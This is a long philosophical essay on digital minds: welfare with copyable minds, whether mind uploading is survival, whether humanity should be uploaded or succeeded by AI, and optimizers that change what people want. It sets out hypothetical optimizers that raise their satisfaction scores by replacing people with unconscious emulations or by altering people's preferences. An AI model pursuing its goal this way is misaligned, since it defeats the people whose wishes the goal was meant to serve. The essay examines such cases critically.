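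Welfare payments can't be divided indefinitely, because each recipient needs a minimum to live on. If a basic income were paid equally to humans and digital minds, then as the digital population grew, the payment could fall below what a human needs while still being enough for a digital mind. Paying according to benefit would be worse for humans, since the money that keeps one person alive for a day might keep a digital mind alive for a year. To protect humans, a government would have to restrict copying or favour humans over beings with equal status and greater need.

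### Cheap workers and deleted minds

Governments might also have to restrict copying to prevent extreme competition like that in the economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes a world of copied human minds. Shulman and Bostrom, citing Hanson's earlier work, explain that as long as a digital worker earns more than it costs to run, someone can profit by making another. Each new worker pushes wages down, until they barely cover the cost of hardware and energy. Neither humans who depend on wages nor older digital minds that need more hardware for the same work could survive on so little.

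If life at the lowest wage is just worth living, the total view favours making as many workers as possible, which is close to the repugnant conclusion. Caviola's participants, who rejected a billion people at 50, would probably reject this world too. But low wages don't necessarily mean low welfare, since a digital mind doesn't need much money to be happy. Knowing that the workers are poor is therefore not enough to judge the world.

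Competition would also shorten lives. An employer could delete an outdated mind and immediately run a newer one on the same hardware. Suppose each year of life is worth 1 unit. One mind that lives for 50 years and 50 minds that live for a year each both produce 50 units, so the two outcomes are equally good on the total view. If each death is also bad in itself and subtracts half a unit, the totals are 49.5 and 25. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a mind deleted young may also suffer an injustice if others can live out long lives.

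The firmest judgment in this area is probably against deleting a mind that understands what is about to happen and begs to continue. A human who begged in the same way would have a strong claim to live, and having been copied does not seem to weaken that claim. Nobody seems to have as firm a judgment about two copies that are still exactly alike, one of which stops painlessly without warning. The remaining copy has all the same memories and hopes. Under Duplication one stream of experience has ended, and under Unification none has. If the two had spent even a week apart, the deleted copy's memories of that week would be lost, and it is unclear how long a separation would make the deletion as bad as an ordinary death.

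## Uploading a person: survival or death

Mind uploading means replacing a brain with a digital emulation, a computer model that imitates the brain closely enough to preserve the mind. Philosophers disagree about whether a person who is scanned and uploaded would survive, even when they agree about everything the scanner does.

Her question has three parts: whether the emulation would be conscious, whether it would be her or a new person with her memories, and, if it would be a new person, whether she should mind. She could think that the emulation would be conscious but no more her than an identical twin would be, and still think that leaving such a twin behind is nearly as good as surviving.

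### Kinds of uploading

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes three main methods.

- In destructive uploading, technicians freeze the brain, cut it into thin layers and record the neurons and connections in each one. They then load the record into a computer model. Nothing usable remains of the brain.
- In gradual uploading, a tiny device attaches itself to a neuron, learns to imitate it and takes its place. Such devices replace one neuron after another until none are left.
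- In non-destructive uploading, a scanner records the brain without harming it, so the original person and the emulation both exist afterwards.

Chalmers also considers rebuilding a dead person's mind from videos, writings, medical data and other people's memories.

Nobody has uploaded a person by any of these methods. Neuroscientists have made the most progress in recording connections. In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of roughly a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, along with recordings of its neurons' activity. A human brain is about a million times that size. An emulation would also need to capture how each neuron responds to its inputs and how the connections change as the animal learns,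 which a wiring diagram alone does not show. The thought experiments avoid these problems by stipulating that the emulation is perfect.

### Whether an emulation would be conscious

According to biological theories, only living things can be conscious. According to functionalism, consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. Chalmers favours functionalism. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce consciousness, but he points out that nobody knows how neurons do it either, and he sees no difference in principle between the two.

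His main argument uses gradual uploading. It assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does, so each replacement gives exactly the same outputs as the original. The person therefore behaves as she would have done anyway, and continues to say that she is conscious. Her consciousness could do one of three things:

1. It could vanish suddenly. Replacing a single neuron, or even part of one, would then end a rich mental life.
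2. It could fade. At some stage she might see in black and white while sincerely insisting that she sees colours.
3. It could remain throughout.

Chalmers thinks it extremely unlikely that consciousness would suddenly disappear, and doubts that a normally functioning person could be so wrong about her own experience. He concludes that consciousness would remain even after the last neuron was gone.

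A biological theorist can accept that consciousness fades as artificial neurons replace the originals. The artificial neurons copy the originals' outputs, so the person would say she sees colours whether or not she does. Her testimony is therefore not evidence against fading. Chalmers predicts that once people have friends with partly artificial brains, few will doubt that these friends are conscious. He may be right, but their behaviour would be just as persuasive if they were no longer conscious.

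### The argument for pessimism

Suppose that a scanner uploads a man called Dave without harming him. Chalmers calls the man who walks out "BioDave" and the emulation "DigiDave". It seems natural that BioDave keeps Dave's house and friends, because he is Dave. Chalmers turns this into an argument against surviving destructive uploading:

1. If the brain is still there, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the brain is still there, he is not Dave when the scanner destroys it.
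3. So Dave does not survive destructive uploading.

Closest-continuer theorists reject premise 2. They think a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to him, which is BioDave if BioDave exists and DigiDave otherwise. The drawback is that Dave's survival then depends on what happens to something else. If a technician forgets to destroy the brain, DigiDave is somebody new, even though the computer is running exactly the same program.

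An optimist could instead reject premise 1 and say that DigiDave is Dave even while BioDave is alive. But BioDave has at least as good a claim to being Dave, and if both of them are Dave, they are the same person. This is hard to believe once the two start having different experiences.

The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider doubt that people would survive uploading, even if emulations were conscious. One reason is that people, like other objects, seem to follow continuous paths through space. If Dave's data is sent to a computer in another city, his brain does not travel with it, so to survive he would have to jump from one place to the other. The jump is not a problem for someone who thinks of a person as a pattern, more like a novel than a printed copy of it. But a novel can be in many places at once, and it is much less clear that a person can.

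### The argument for optimism

Chalmers's opposing argument starts with a slower procedure, in which surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with silicon every month for 100 months.

1. Each month's Dave is the same person as the previous month's.
2. If a is the same person as b, and b is the same person as c, then a is the same person as c. So the fully artificial Dave is the original Dave.
3. If Dave survives gradual uploading, he also survives instant uploading.
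4. So Dave survives instant destructive uploading.

Anyone who denies premise 1 has to say that replacing 1% of a brain can kill someone. Surgeons could work in smaller steps, down to single neurons, and it is hard to believe that losing one could be fatal.

A pessimist might answer that survival comes in degrees. If Dave survives to a degree of 99% each month and the losses compound, the figure falls to about 37% after 100 months. But ordinary bodies also replace their matter, so similar reasoning would imply that everyone is slowly dying through normal metabolism.

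*You Survive Teletransportation* makes a similar comparison with the teletransporter, an imaginary machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere from new matter. The human body is 55 to 65% water, all of which is replaced every few weeks. The article's guess is that virtually all of a person's atoms change within a few years. It argues that the teletransporter differs only in speed, and asks why speed should matter. One answer is that in ordinary life new atoms join a body that is already working, whereas the teletransporter has to start another body from scratch. A reader could also accept the comparison and conclude that ordinary survival matters less than people think.

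Pessimists can use the same answer against premise 3. Most people would say that a ship remains the same ship if sailors replace its planks one at a time, but not if they burn it and build a duplicate. Perhaps a person, too, survives only by passing through intermediate stages. Chalmers considers this the pessimist's best reply, though he suspects that the question about the ship is partly verbal, unlike the question about survival.

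Chalmers's argument for survival is strongest when Dave stays awake during the replacement. If changing a few neurons doesn't interrupt his consciousness, a single stream of experience continues throughout, and it is hard to see what else survival could require. The faster the procedure, the more of the brain changes from one moment to the next, and the less clear it is that the stream continues. Chalmers would happily upload gradually. He leans towards optimism about destructive uploading too, but would hesitate to try it.

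### Fission and what matters

According to Chalmers, the optimist's best reply to the case of BioDave and DigiDave comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines that surgeons transplant the two halves of a person's brain into different bodies, and that each half can support her memories and character. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If the surgeons transplanted only the left half and destroyed the right, she would survive. The same is true the other way round.
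2. If both transplants succeed, there are two people afterwards. She can't be the same person as both, because they are not the same person as each other.
3. Neither has a better claim than the other, so she is not the same person as either.
4. Yet her relation to each of them is as close as it would have been if only one transplant had succeeded, so this outcome can't be as bad as death.
5. So she can have everything that matters in survival without being the same person as anyone who exists afterwards.

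For Parfit, what matters is the continuation of memories, intentions and character, which he calls relation R. Dave has this relation to both BioDave and DigiDave, so an optimist can accept that DigiDave is not Dave and still recommend uploading.

This is harder to accept from BioDave's position. Suppose a doctor tells him after the scan that the machine damaged his heart and that he will die tomorrow. DigiDave has all of BioDave's memories up to the scan. On Parfit's view, BioDave will therefore lose only about a day of memories and should regard his death as nearly as good as surviving. Parfit accepted this conclusion in a similar teletransporter case, but BioDave may well be terrified.

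Gäb (2023), in *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, gives a reason for the fear. He wants to know whether any future experiences will be his, and he thinks this can't be determined from facts about memory or character. He imagines linking two brains so that one person's thoughts replace the other's. Both see the same flower and feel the same about it, but each still has his own experience. He infers that a "minimal self", a particular point of view on the world, is separate from everything that makes him the person called Sebastian. He thinks there is a definite answer to whether this self would wake up in the computer, but that nobody knows how to find it.

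Gäb relies on being able to imagine himself with a different body, character and past. But people can imagine impossible things, so this does not prove that the self is separate from them. He also admits that he doesn't know how his minimal self lasts from one day to the next, but he is sure that it does because his experiences continue to be his. An upload would have the same evidence when it woke up, so either it could also be sure that it had survived, or Gäb can't be sure that he survived last night.

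On Michael Cerullo's branching view, consciousness continues wherever a person's psychological structure continues, so after a non-destructive scan Dave carries on as both BioDave and DigiDave. This view gives a clear answer in each of these cases, but its defenders have to explain how one person can become two people who disagree with each other.

Lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame present a psychological view on which a person is a collection of "person-stages" that are psychologically related in the right way. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out that two such collections can share their early stages, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. BioDave and DigiDave would then be two people who had the same childhood. This avoids saying that one person is two, but it implies that two people were already in the scanner.

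### What philosophers think

The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked about both machines.

| Case | Survival | Death | Other | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain replaced by digital emulation | 27% | 54% | 19% | 1,016 |
| Teletransporter using new matter | 35% | 40% | 26% | 1,575 |

Answers to the two questions correlated at 0.65, so people who thought they would survive one machine tended to think they would survive the other.

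A teletransporter builds a living brain, so doubts about computer consciousness don't apply, yet 40% of respondents chose death. Such doubts could add to the share who chose death for uploading. On another question in the survey, 27% of 1,092 respondents rejected the idea that some future AI systems are conscious. Even if they all thought that uploading means death, they would account for only about half of the 54% who chose that answer. The other half must be unsure about machine consciousness, or think that the emulation would be conscious but a different person.

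Theories of personal identity explain part of the disagreement. Chalmers reports that in the 2009 survey, philosophers who favoured a psychological view preferred survival to death by 67% to 22% in the teletransporter case, while those who favoured a biological view preferred death by 70% to 12%. Those who think identity is a further fact, beyond body and psychology, were more evenly split, with 47% for death and 33% for survival. In 2020, 44% of respondents favoured the psychological view, but only 27% thought people survive uploading. Many philosophers evidently think identity depends on psychology but don't conclude that a digital emulation would be the same person.

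Opinion on the teletransporter changed little between the two surveys. In comparable departments, 36% chose survival both times, while the share choosing death rose from 31% to 34%. The uploading result is harder to interpret, because "brain replaced by digital emulation" could mean a replacement that takes years or an instant, and Chalmers is much more confident about the slow kind. Some of the 54% might accept gradual uploading.

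Few philosophers think there is "no fact of the matter" about survival. SelfAwarePatterns, a blog that examined the detailed results, puts that answer at 4% for uploading and 7% for the teletransporter, or roughly 40 and 110 people. Some of the other answers reject the case instead of judging it. In PhilPeople's *My Survey Responses*, one philosopher says that replacing a brain with a digital emulation is impossible. That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether anyone would survive if it were possible.

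### What other people think

Researchers have paid much less attention to what the public thinks. Laakasuo (2023) notes that earlier work on the psychology of life-extension technologies did not focus on people's moral reactions. Such reactions also differ from judgments about survival, because someone can condemn uploading as unnatural or unfair and still believe that the person survives it.

The question is partly practical for people who sign up for cryonics, which preserves bodies at low temperature in the hope of reviving them, because future technicians might find it easier to scan a frozen brain than to repair it. Frozen Futures' *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2* reports that about half of respondents thought a destructive upload would be them in the ways that matter. The survey's organiser says that most people he has met on either side consider the other side's view ridiculous.

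In the survey, 43% of respondents said they would care as much about the person they would be 200 years after a destructive upload as about themselves now. The organiser wonders whether they would really accept a 1% risk of dying today as readily as a 1% risk of that person dying in 200 years. Some may have meant only that the upload would be them, without considering what they would give up for it.

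These respondents chose to take a survey about cryonics, and people who think uploading is death have less reason to want to be revived that way, so the percentages are a poor guide to public opinion. Even in this group, about 45% denied that anything non-organic could be conscious.

### Choosing without knowing

People may have to decide whether to upload before anyone settles whether a person survives it. In *From Carbon to Silicon*, a thesis defending survival through uploading, Taveira (2025) imagines a patient with hours to live after a car crash. Doctors can upload her mind to a computer that controls a new, brainless body, or try a dangerous transplant of her brain into such a body.

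Suppose the transplant works 20% of the time and the upload never fails technically. If she cares only about surviving, she should choose the upload if she thinks there is more than a 20% chance that it preserves her. Someone who is 70% sure that uploading is death would have to answer "death" in a survey, but should choose to upload here. A healthy person with the same opinion should refuse, because she would be risking a life she could otherwise keep.

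Gäb considers a patient who will certainly die without uploading, and concludes that she should probably accept because she has nothing to lose. She might still have something to lose if the company that owns the computer could mistreat her or never let her die. He also assumes that there is a fact about whether she would survive, and that she can be uncertain about it. If the dispute is instead about how to use the word "survive", a 30% chance of survival isn't the chance of any particular outcome.

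### Facts, words and concern

Whether emulations are conscious is a question of fact. If they feel nothing, no one survives destructive uploading, and most optimists would presumably agree that it is death. But the teletransporter results suggest that even if everyone accepted that emulations are conscious, many people would still disagree about whether uploading is survival. They could know every detail of Dave's scan, and of what BioDave and DigiDave think and feel, without agreeing on which of them is Dave.

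Gäb would say that they are missing a fact. Parfit would say that once they know how the bodies, brains and experiences are connected, there is nothing more to discover. On his view, they are using "same person" differently. As with "happy", people learned the phrase from ordinary cases, in which body, memory and stream of consciousness go together. A government could decide that DigiDave inherits Dave's house, but that decision would not comfort a patient who fears she will never wake up.

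Until now, losing one's brain has meant losing everything else too, so people would have learned to fear it whether or not identity is a further fact. Her fear therefore does not prove that Gäb is right. On Parfit's view, she still faces a question about what to care about, because she might know that the emulation will remember her life and finish her work and still ask whether that is enough.

Researchers could try to separate these disagreements by telling people to assume that the emulation is conscious, then asking whether it would be the same person and how much pain they would accept today to spare it worse pain later. If two people disagreed about identity but would accept the same amount of pain, their dispute would be largely verbal. If one would accept as much pain for the emulation as for her own future self, and the other only as much as for a stranger, their disagreement would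 be about more than words. The researchers would then have to ask why, since one person might refuse because she believes the pain will not be hers, while another might think there is no further fact about whose pain it is and still care mainly about the body she has now.

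## Uploading humanity: continuation or replacement

A dying patient who uploads her mind risks only what is left of her own life. A strong optimizer might upload everyone, because emulations need no food and little space, and it would then risk replacing all of humanity rather than continuing it.

If one person's emulation feels nothing, everyone's does, so people would share a single risk. Suppose all 8 billion people in the world upload, and there is a 10% chance that uploading ends consciousness. If the risk were independent for each person, as in ordinary surgery, about 800 million people would die. With a shared risk, the expected number of deaths is still 800 million, but there is a 90% chance that nobody dies and a 10% chance that everybody does.

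Destructive scanning also leaves no original brains to revive if uploading turns out to be a mistake. The optimizer could instead freeze the brains and scan them nondestructively, but the emulations would then decide whether to revive the originals, and if they all seem to be doing well, they might see little reason to.

Some people would refuse to be uploaded. More than half of the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey regard uploading as death, and on their view, forcing someone to upload would be killing them. Letting people refuse also guarantees that someone survives even if uploading is death. But the refusers might come to depend on an uploaded majority for energy and land, and parents would have to choose for their children.

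### Three readings of the same world

Imagine that the optimizer has finished. Every brain is gone, and computers run 8 billion emulations who work, marry, argue and report that they are happier than before. This world has three possible descriptions:

- Humanity lives on. The emulations are conscious, and they are the people who went into the scanners.
- Something else of value has succeeded humanity. The emulations are conscious, but they are new people with dead people's memories.
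- Everyone is dead and nothing is felt. The emulations process information as brains did, without any experience.

Every measurement of the computers would give the same result under all three descriptions.

"Humanity" can also mean a species. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* (2026) argues that a future in which everyone has become a digital mind would be human extinction. For the biological species, this is true even on the first reading, in which nobody has died. Someone who values the species itself will see that as a loss, though someone who cares about persons may not. The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (2026) adds that uploads could share memories and personality traits until they merged into a single hive mind, in which case humanity could survive the scanning but disappear later.

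### Why the uploads' testimony can't settle it

The obvious way to find out what happened is to ask the emulations. The argument that this won't work goes as follows:

1. A perfect emulation gives the same outputs as the brain it replaced would have given.
2. A person who came through the procedure unharmed would say that she was conscious and still herself.
3. So the emulation will say this whichever of the three readings is true.
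4. A report supports one hypothesis over another only if the report is more likely under the first.
5. So the emulations' reports do not support any of the three readings over the others.

The odds on a hypothesis after a report equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the report's probability if the hypothesis is true to its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here the ratio is 1, because emulations would say they are conscious whether or not they are. Someone who was 60% confident that emulations are conscious should still be 60% confident after hearing 8 billion of them say so. The number of witnesses doesn't help, because if they were wrong, they would all be wrong for the same reason.

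Premise 1 is a stipulation, and real emulations might not satisfy it. An upload who complained that she had lost her colour vision or her childhood memories would reveal a technical fault, so a lack of complaints is evidence against such faults. It is also evidence against theories on which consciousness moves the body in ways no computer could imitate, since emulations should malfunction if such a theory were true. But uploads' testimony can't be evidence against theories on which an emulation behaves perfectly and feels nothing.

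Some philosophers would say that premise 3 describes an impossible case. PhilPapers asked about "zombies", beings physically identical to people but without consciousness. Of 1,610 respondents, 24% thought them possible, 37% conceivable but not possible, and 16% inconceivable. But an emulation is not physically identical to a brain, so a person can reject zombies and still believe that computers feel nothing. Functionalists reject that belief too, and may well be right, but they do so because of the argument for functionalism, not because of anything an upload says.

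The reasoning applies less strongly to other people, even though we can't observe their experience either. Each of us knows that our own brain is conscious, and other people's brains resemble it in material, structure and origin. An emulation shares the structure only in the sense that a computer reproduces how the brain's parts affect one another, and whether that is enough for consciousness is disputed.

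Testimony is even weaker evidence about personal identity. After a non-destructive scan, both the man who walks out and his emulation sincerely claim to be Dave. The emulation would make this claim even with Dave sitting beside it, so the same claim after his death is no evidence of whether he survived.

### Evidence that could bear on consciousness

Researchers can learn more from living brains, where reports do vary with experience. People with blindsight, which results from damage to the visual cortex, can often point to objects that they say they can't see. Researchers can compare these patients with other people to find out which brain processes accompany experience, and then look for those processes in an emulation.

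Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, another essay by Scott Alexander, observes that human consciousness seems to go along with brain waves, and that existing AI systems have nothing like them. An emulation would calculate the waves without necessarily producing the electrical activity. Studying human patients can't show whether the calculation is enough for consciousness, because in them the two always occur together. Alexander's learner couldn't tell what "happy" meant for the same reason.

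Brown (2024), in *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?*, accepts that consciousness seems inaccessible to outsiders, which makes it hard for them to know whether an upload has worked, but thinks a theory could overcome this. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that consciousness is closely tied to organisms' need to communicate their internal states. If a good theory of that sort identified consciousness with certain ways of monitoring and reporting one's own states, an emulation that had them would be conscious. Outsiders could then judge whether an upload had worked by inspecting how the emulation operates and relying on the theory's success in explaining human beings.

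Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner have proposed a test for consciousness in artificial minds that have never encountered human talk about it. If such a machine began to wonder on its own whether it could outlive its body, that would be some evidence that it was conscious. An upload can't take this test, because it inherits memories of such talk from the brain it copies.

### A society with nobody in it

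In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a society full of structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, in which no being is conscious or has welfare that matters morally. He calls it "a Disneyland with no children". On Slate Star Codex, Alexander reads him as worrying that consciousness may not be the most productive use of resources. If a program without consciousness did the same work using slightly less energy, competing firms would prefer it, and so would an optimizer that was indifferent to consciousness.

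Suppose an optimizer's score is the number of minds that report satisfaction of at least 8 out of 10. If 6 billion people alive today would do so, the present world scores 6 billion. A trillion unconscious emulations that all report 10 would score a trillion, about 167 times as much. Also requiring each mind to say that it is conscious would not lower the emulations' score, because they would all say so. The designers could require every mind to be a detailed emulation of a human brain, which would exclude programs that merely print "10", but the emulations might still feel nothing.

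Most people would probably judge this society to be worthless, or nearly so. Alexander calls the permanent loss of consciousness "maybe a total loss". A desire theorist might object that an unconscious system can have and satisfy desires, but few people seem to care about the desires of something that feels nothing. In the experience machine and the copied populations, people know the facts but are unsure how to judge them. Their verdict on an unconscious society is fairly clear, but they have no way of knowing whether a given society is unconscious.

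### An illustrative decision

A hypothetical example separates uncertainty about facts from disagreement about values. Suppose two planners agree that emulations have a 60% chance of being conscious and, if they are conscious, a 50% chance of being the same people as the originals. The first planner values good lives whoever lives them, and the second cares only about the people who already exist.

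| Outcome | Payoff for the first planner | Payoff for the second planner |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays biological | 100 | 100 |
| Uploads are conscious and the same people | 300 | 300 |
| Uploads are conscious but new people | 300 | 0 |
| Uploads are not conscious | 0 | 0 |

Uploading everyone has an expected value of 0.6 × 300 = 180 for the first planner, who should go ahead, and 0.6 × 0.5 × 300 = 90 for the second, who should not.

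The first planner should upload everyone if c is above one third, whatever the value of s. The second should do so only if c × s is above one third, so both probabilities matter equally. Consciousness is the more important question overall, because neither planner should upload anyone if c is below one third.

Learning the facts could widen the planners' disagreement. If both became certain that emulations are conscious but are new people, uploading would be worth 300 to the first planner and nothing to the second. No probability could express this disagreement, because it concerns how much the new people's lives count compared with the old people's deaths. On Parfit's view, s isn't the probability of a hidden fact either, so a planner who agrees with him should replace it with a judgment about how much psychological continuity is worth.

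Even the first planner could gain by waiting. Suppose research would reveal whether emulations are conscious but reduce the total value by 10 units. She would upload everyone if they were conscious and nobody if they weren't, for an expected value of 0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 210, compared with 180 for uploading everyone now. This gain depends on the research settling the question. If she ran a pilot group of uploads and they all said they felt fine, she would lose the 10 units and c would stay at 0.6.

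### Whether successors would be good enough

Real people have held views like the first planner's. The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed a post-biological future that would belong to "the children of our minds". Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, which opposes such views, reports that the computer scientist Richard Sutton considers succession to AI inevitable and thinks people should not resist it. But even if succession is inevitable, it does not follow that people should not resist it. Death is inevitable too, and people still have good reason to postpone it.

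Robin Hanson argues that our distant descendants would have values foreign to us even if they were biological, just as our values would be foreign to our ancestors. He concludes that people who accept that prospect should be more tolerant of artificial descendants. This is a fair challenge to anyone who objects only to a change in values. It does not apply to those who object to the third reading, since biological descendants would at least be conscious, or to those who object to losing people who are alive now.

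Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, hopes for a "worthy successor". According to TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, he defines it as an entity with more capability, intelligence and ability to survive than all of humanity, and "(subsequently) moral value". The definition assumes that moral value follows from the other traits, which needs an argument, because Bostrom's empty society could be extremely capable. The former congressman Brad Carson did not share Faggella's hope. At a symposium Faggella organized, he told the other guests that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

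Alexander takes a middle position. He would be more willing to accept AI successors if they were conscious and clearly many distinct individuals. The second condition would rule out even a blissfully happy hive mind. Someone who cared only about total welfare would have no reason to require distinct individuals, so Alexander must value something about separate lives besides the pleasure in them.

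Opponents of succession have several complaints, which need different answers. The Nation asks who would own the computers, and predicts that the rich would keep uploading for themselves. Free access and public ownership would solve that problem, but would not answer someone who thinks uploading is death. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that nobody voted to build machines that could replace people. A vote would answer this complaint, but it would also let a majority risk the lives of the minority.

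A person can also think highly of the successors and still oppose the replacement. She might be delighted if engineers grew a forest with glowing mushrooms and no ticks, but horrified by a plan to replace every wild forest with one like it. This attitude is consistent, but an optimizer that scores each forest separately and adds up the scores can't represent it.

People who build AI may hold their views for reasons unrelated to whether those views are true. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) argues that such people feel a tension between wanting to be heroes and working on something dangerous, and that ideas spread more easily if they relieve this tension. Successionism is one such idea, because it holds that even the replacement of humanity would be a good outcome. This may explain why some people hold the view, but it does not show that the view is false. The opposing view may also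 have a cause unrelated to its truth, since evolution presumably gave people a bias in favour of their own kind.

Surveys give only indirect evidence of what everyone else thinks. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) found that 69% of American adults in 2023 supported a ban on sentient AI, while 38% supported legal rights for it. The ban would still allow machines that feel nothing, which would be the worst successors, so supporting it does not amount to rejecting all successors. Thornton found that people have become more favourable to mind uploading and that more of them would upload if their body were dying. She introduced the idea through stories about two uploaded characters, which may encourage readers to assume that the characters survived. Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) disagreed about whether the public would recognize digital minds and support rights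 for them.

Philosophers disagree about whether any future AI systems will be conscious. In the PhilPapers survey, 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some will be, 27% rejected it or leaned against it, and about a third did neither. Someone who expects some future AI to be conscious may still doubt that emulations will be, or may expect conscious emulations but not want them to replace humanity.

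### Uploading without a decision

Humanity could also upload itself without anyone choosing that outcome. The Nation reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested a merger with AI might start with people becoming close friends with a chatbot. Later, a worker might replace a failing part of her memory with an implant and find it works better than the original. Her colleagues would then have to get implants too or fall behind.

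In an invented example, each worker earns 100 if all stay biological or all upload. A worker who uploads alone earns 150, and one who alone refuses to upload earns 40. Each worker also values staying biological as much as earning 30.

| One worker's choice | The others stay biological | The others upload |
|---|---|---|
| Stay biological | 130 | 70 |
| Upload | 150 | 100 |

Each worker does better by uploading, whatever the others do. So they all upload and end up with 100, although they could all have had 130 by staying biological. If surveyed, they would all say they preferred the biological world, even though they all freely chose to leave it.

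Chalmers thinks people would survive gradual uploading, which would allow humanity to upload without anyone dying. But if biological theorists are right that only biological systems can be conscious, people's experience could fade over decades. Chalmers also expects that calling partly uploaded people zombies will seem like calling people of another ethnicity zombies. If so, doubters would find it hard to object.

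A government could change the incentives by paying people to stay biological. In the example, any payment above 30 makes refusal the better choice in both columns. The payments would have to start early, because once most people had uploaded, most taxpayers would be emulations who said they had lost nothing.

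## Changing what existing people want

An optimizer that left everyone biological could still make people much easier to satisfy. If its goal is for people to get what they want, it can change either the world or their preferences, and changing their preferences may take far fewer resources. Giving a woman the house by the sea she wants takes land and labour, while making her love the grey room she already has might take only a pill or some months of skilful conversation. She would then really have what she wants, so her score would rise without anyone falsifying it.

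In this invented example, she rates each outcome from 0 to 10.

| Outcome | Rating by her present preferences | Rating by her later preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 5 | 5 |
| Alter her to love the grey room | 1 | 10 |

Whether to alter her depends on which ratings count.

- By her present preferences, leaving her alone is better, by 5 to 1.
- By her later preferences, altering her is better, by 10 to 5.
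- Adding both ratings favours altering her, by 11 to 10. If the present rating has weight w and the later one 1 − w, altering her scores 10 − 9w and leaving her alone scores 5, so only a weight above 5/9 on the present protects her.
- A rule based on what she would endorse on reflection needs facts that the table lacks. Before the change she would probably reject the grey room however long she thought about it, and afterwards she might defend it just as thoughtfully.

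Comparing ratings from before and after the change also assumes that a 10 from the altered woman means twice as much as a 5 from the present one. A drug that merely made her give higher ratings could produce the same table.

### The desire machine

*The Desire Machine*, a philosophy paper, describes an extreme case in which a machine performs minor brain surgery that makes people want everything that actually happens. Unlike users of Nozick's experience machine, they live in the real world and their desires really are satisfied. They also enjoy this, so hedonism and the desire-satisfaction view both imply that people should enter the machine, but the paper takes it to be clear that they should not.

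A desire theorist can't solve this problem by choosing whether to judge a change by her present desires or her later ones. If she judges by her present desires, she will oppose nearly all changes to them, because people who stop wanting something also stop working towards it. By that standard, children should never give up wanting to be astronauts. If she judges by her later desires, she should acquire ones that are easy to satisfy, and take up woodworking rather than dream of Mars. The machine gives people the easiest desires of all, those that reality already satisfies.

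One reply is that desires should change only in ways that make them more coherent with one another, and wanting everything that happens is not a coherent extension of what anyone wants today. But an adult's desires aren't a coherent extension of what she wanted at five either, and people don't usually think growing up was a mistake. Coherence also isn't enough, because a person with no desires is perfectly coherent. Finally, the reply gives only a reason not to enter a world where people want everything that happens. It doesn't refute the claim that the people inside are better off.

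The paper favors a different solution, in which a satisfied desire adds more to well-being the more its object is worth wanting. The machine's users want every injustice in the world to happen, and on this view satisfying that desire does them little good. What is worth wanting can vary between creatures, as dog food is worth wanting for a dog. Most readers will hope for this answer, but the paper acknowledges that it partly abandons the idea that well-being depends on a person's own desires. An optimizer would also need to know what is worth wanting, which is what it was consulting preferences to find out.

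Some of the revulsion at the machine may come from the lethargy of its users, who approve of everything and so have no motive to act. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a gentler case, in which a man can take a pill that replaces his love for his family with new attachments. He would still have accurate beliefs about his relationships and his effect on the world, and he would be better off by every general measure of subjective well-being. Anyone who still thinks he should refuse can't be objecting to deception, and has to explain why he should keep his old attachments when the new ones would be better satisfied.

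### Parfit's addictive drug

*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit 1984) contains the best-known case against adding up satisfied desires. Someone injects you with a drag that makes you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. Neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful, provided you get the dose within an hour, and you will always have plenty. You would mildly have preferred not to become addicted, and you always mildly regret it, because the inconvenience is little more than remembering to carry supplies.

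Suppose satisfying each morning's desire counts for 10, and your unfulfilled wish to be free of the addiction counts for −2 a day. After a year the total is 365 × 8 = 2,920, so the injection made you much better off. Parfit finds this conclusion implausible. He considers ignoring desires that a person would prefer not to have, but this fails because someone in severe pain would also prefer not to have her intense desire for the pain to stop. If that desire didn't count, being in pain would not be bad for her.

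He therefore suggests counting only "global" preferences, which concern a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You would globally prefer not to be an addict both before the injection and after it, so the injection makes your life worse, no matter how many mornings you satisfy the craving.

The solution relies on the drug leaving your opinion of addiction unchanged. A drug that made you glad to be an addict would alter the global preference as well. Parfit also discusses choices that a person would be glad of either way. If he would be only mildly glad to have gone to a party, but very glad to have stayed at home reading *King Lear*, then *King Lear* gives him the better evening. That seems right for evenings, but when applied to the woman in the grey room, the same comparison favours altering her, because she would be much gladder of her life afterwards.

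According to another view, antifrustrationism, creating a desire and then satisfying it does no good, and only avoiding frustrated desires matters. The addict's satisfied mornings then add no value, and her regret makes the injection bad. But the desire machine removes every frustration its users have. An antifrustrationist can reject the machine only by saying that deleting a desire frustrates it. Growing up also removes many desires, so much of it would be bad for the same reason.

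### Adaptive preferences

People adjust their wants to their circumstances without any machine. In the fable, a hungry fox finds grapes that he can't reach and decides that they are too green to eat. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster calls this an adaptive preference, which a person forms by adjusting to what is available. He uses the fox to argue against utilitarianism. The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he was sure he couldn't have them. His indifference is therefore a poor justification for keeping them from him, even though doing so doesn't seem to make him worse off.

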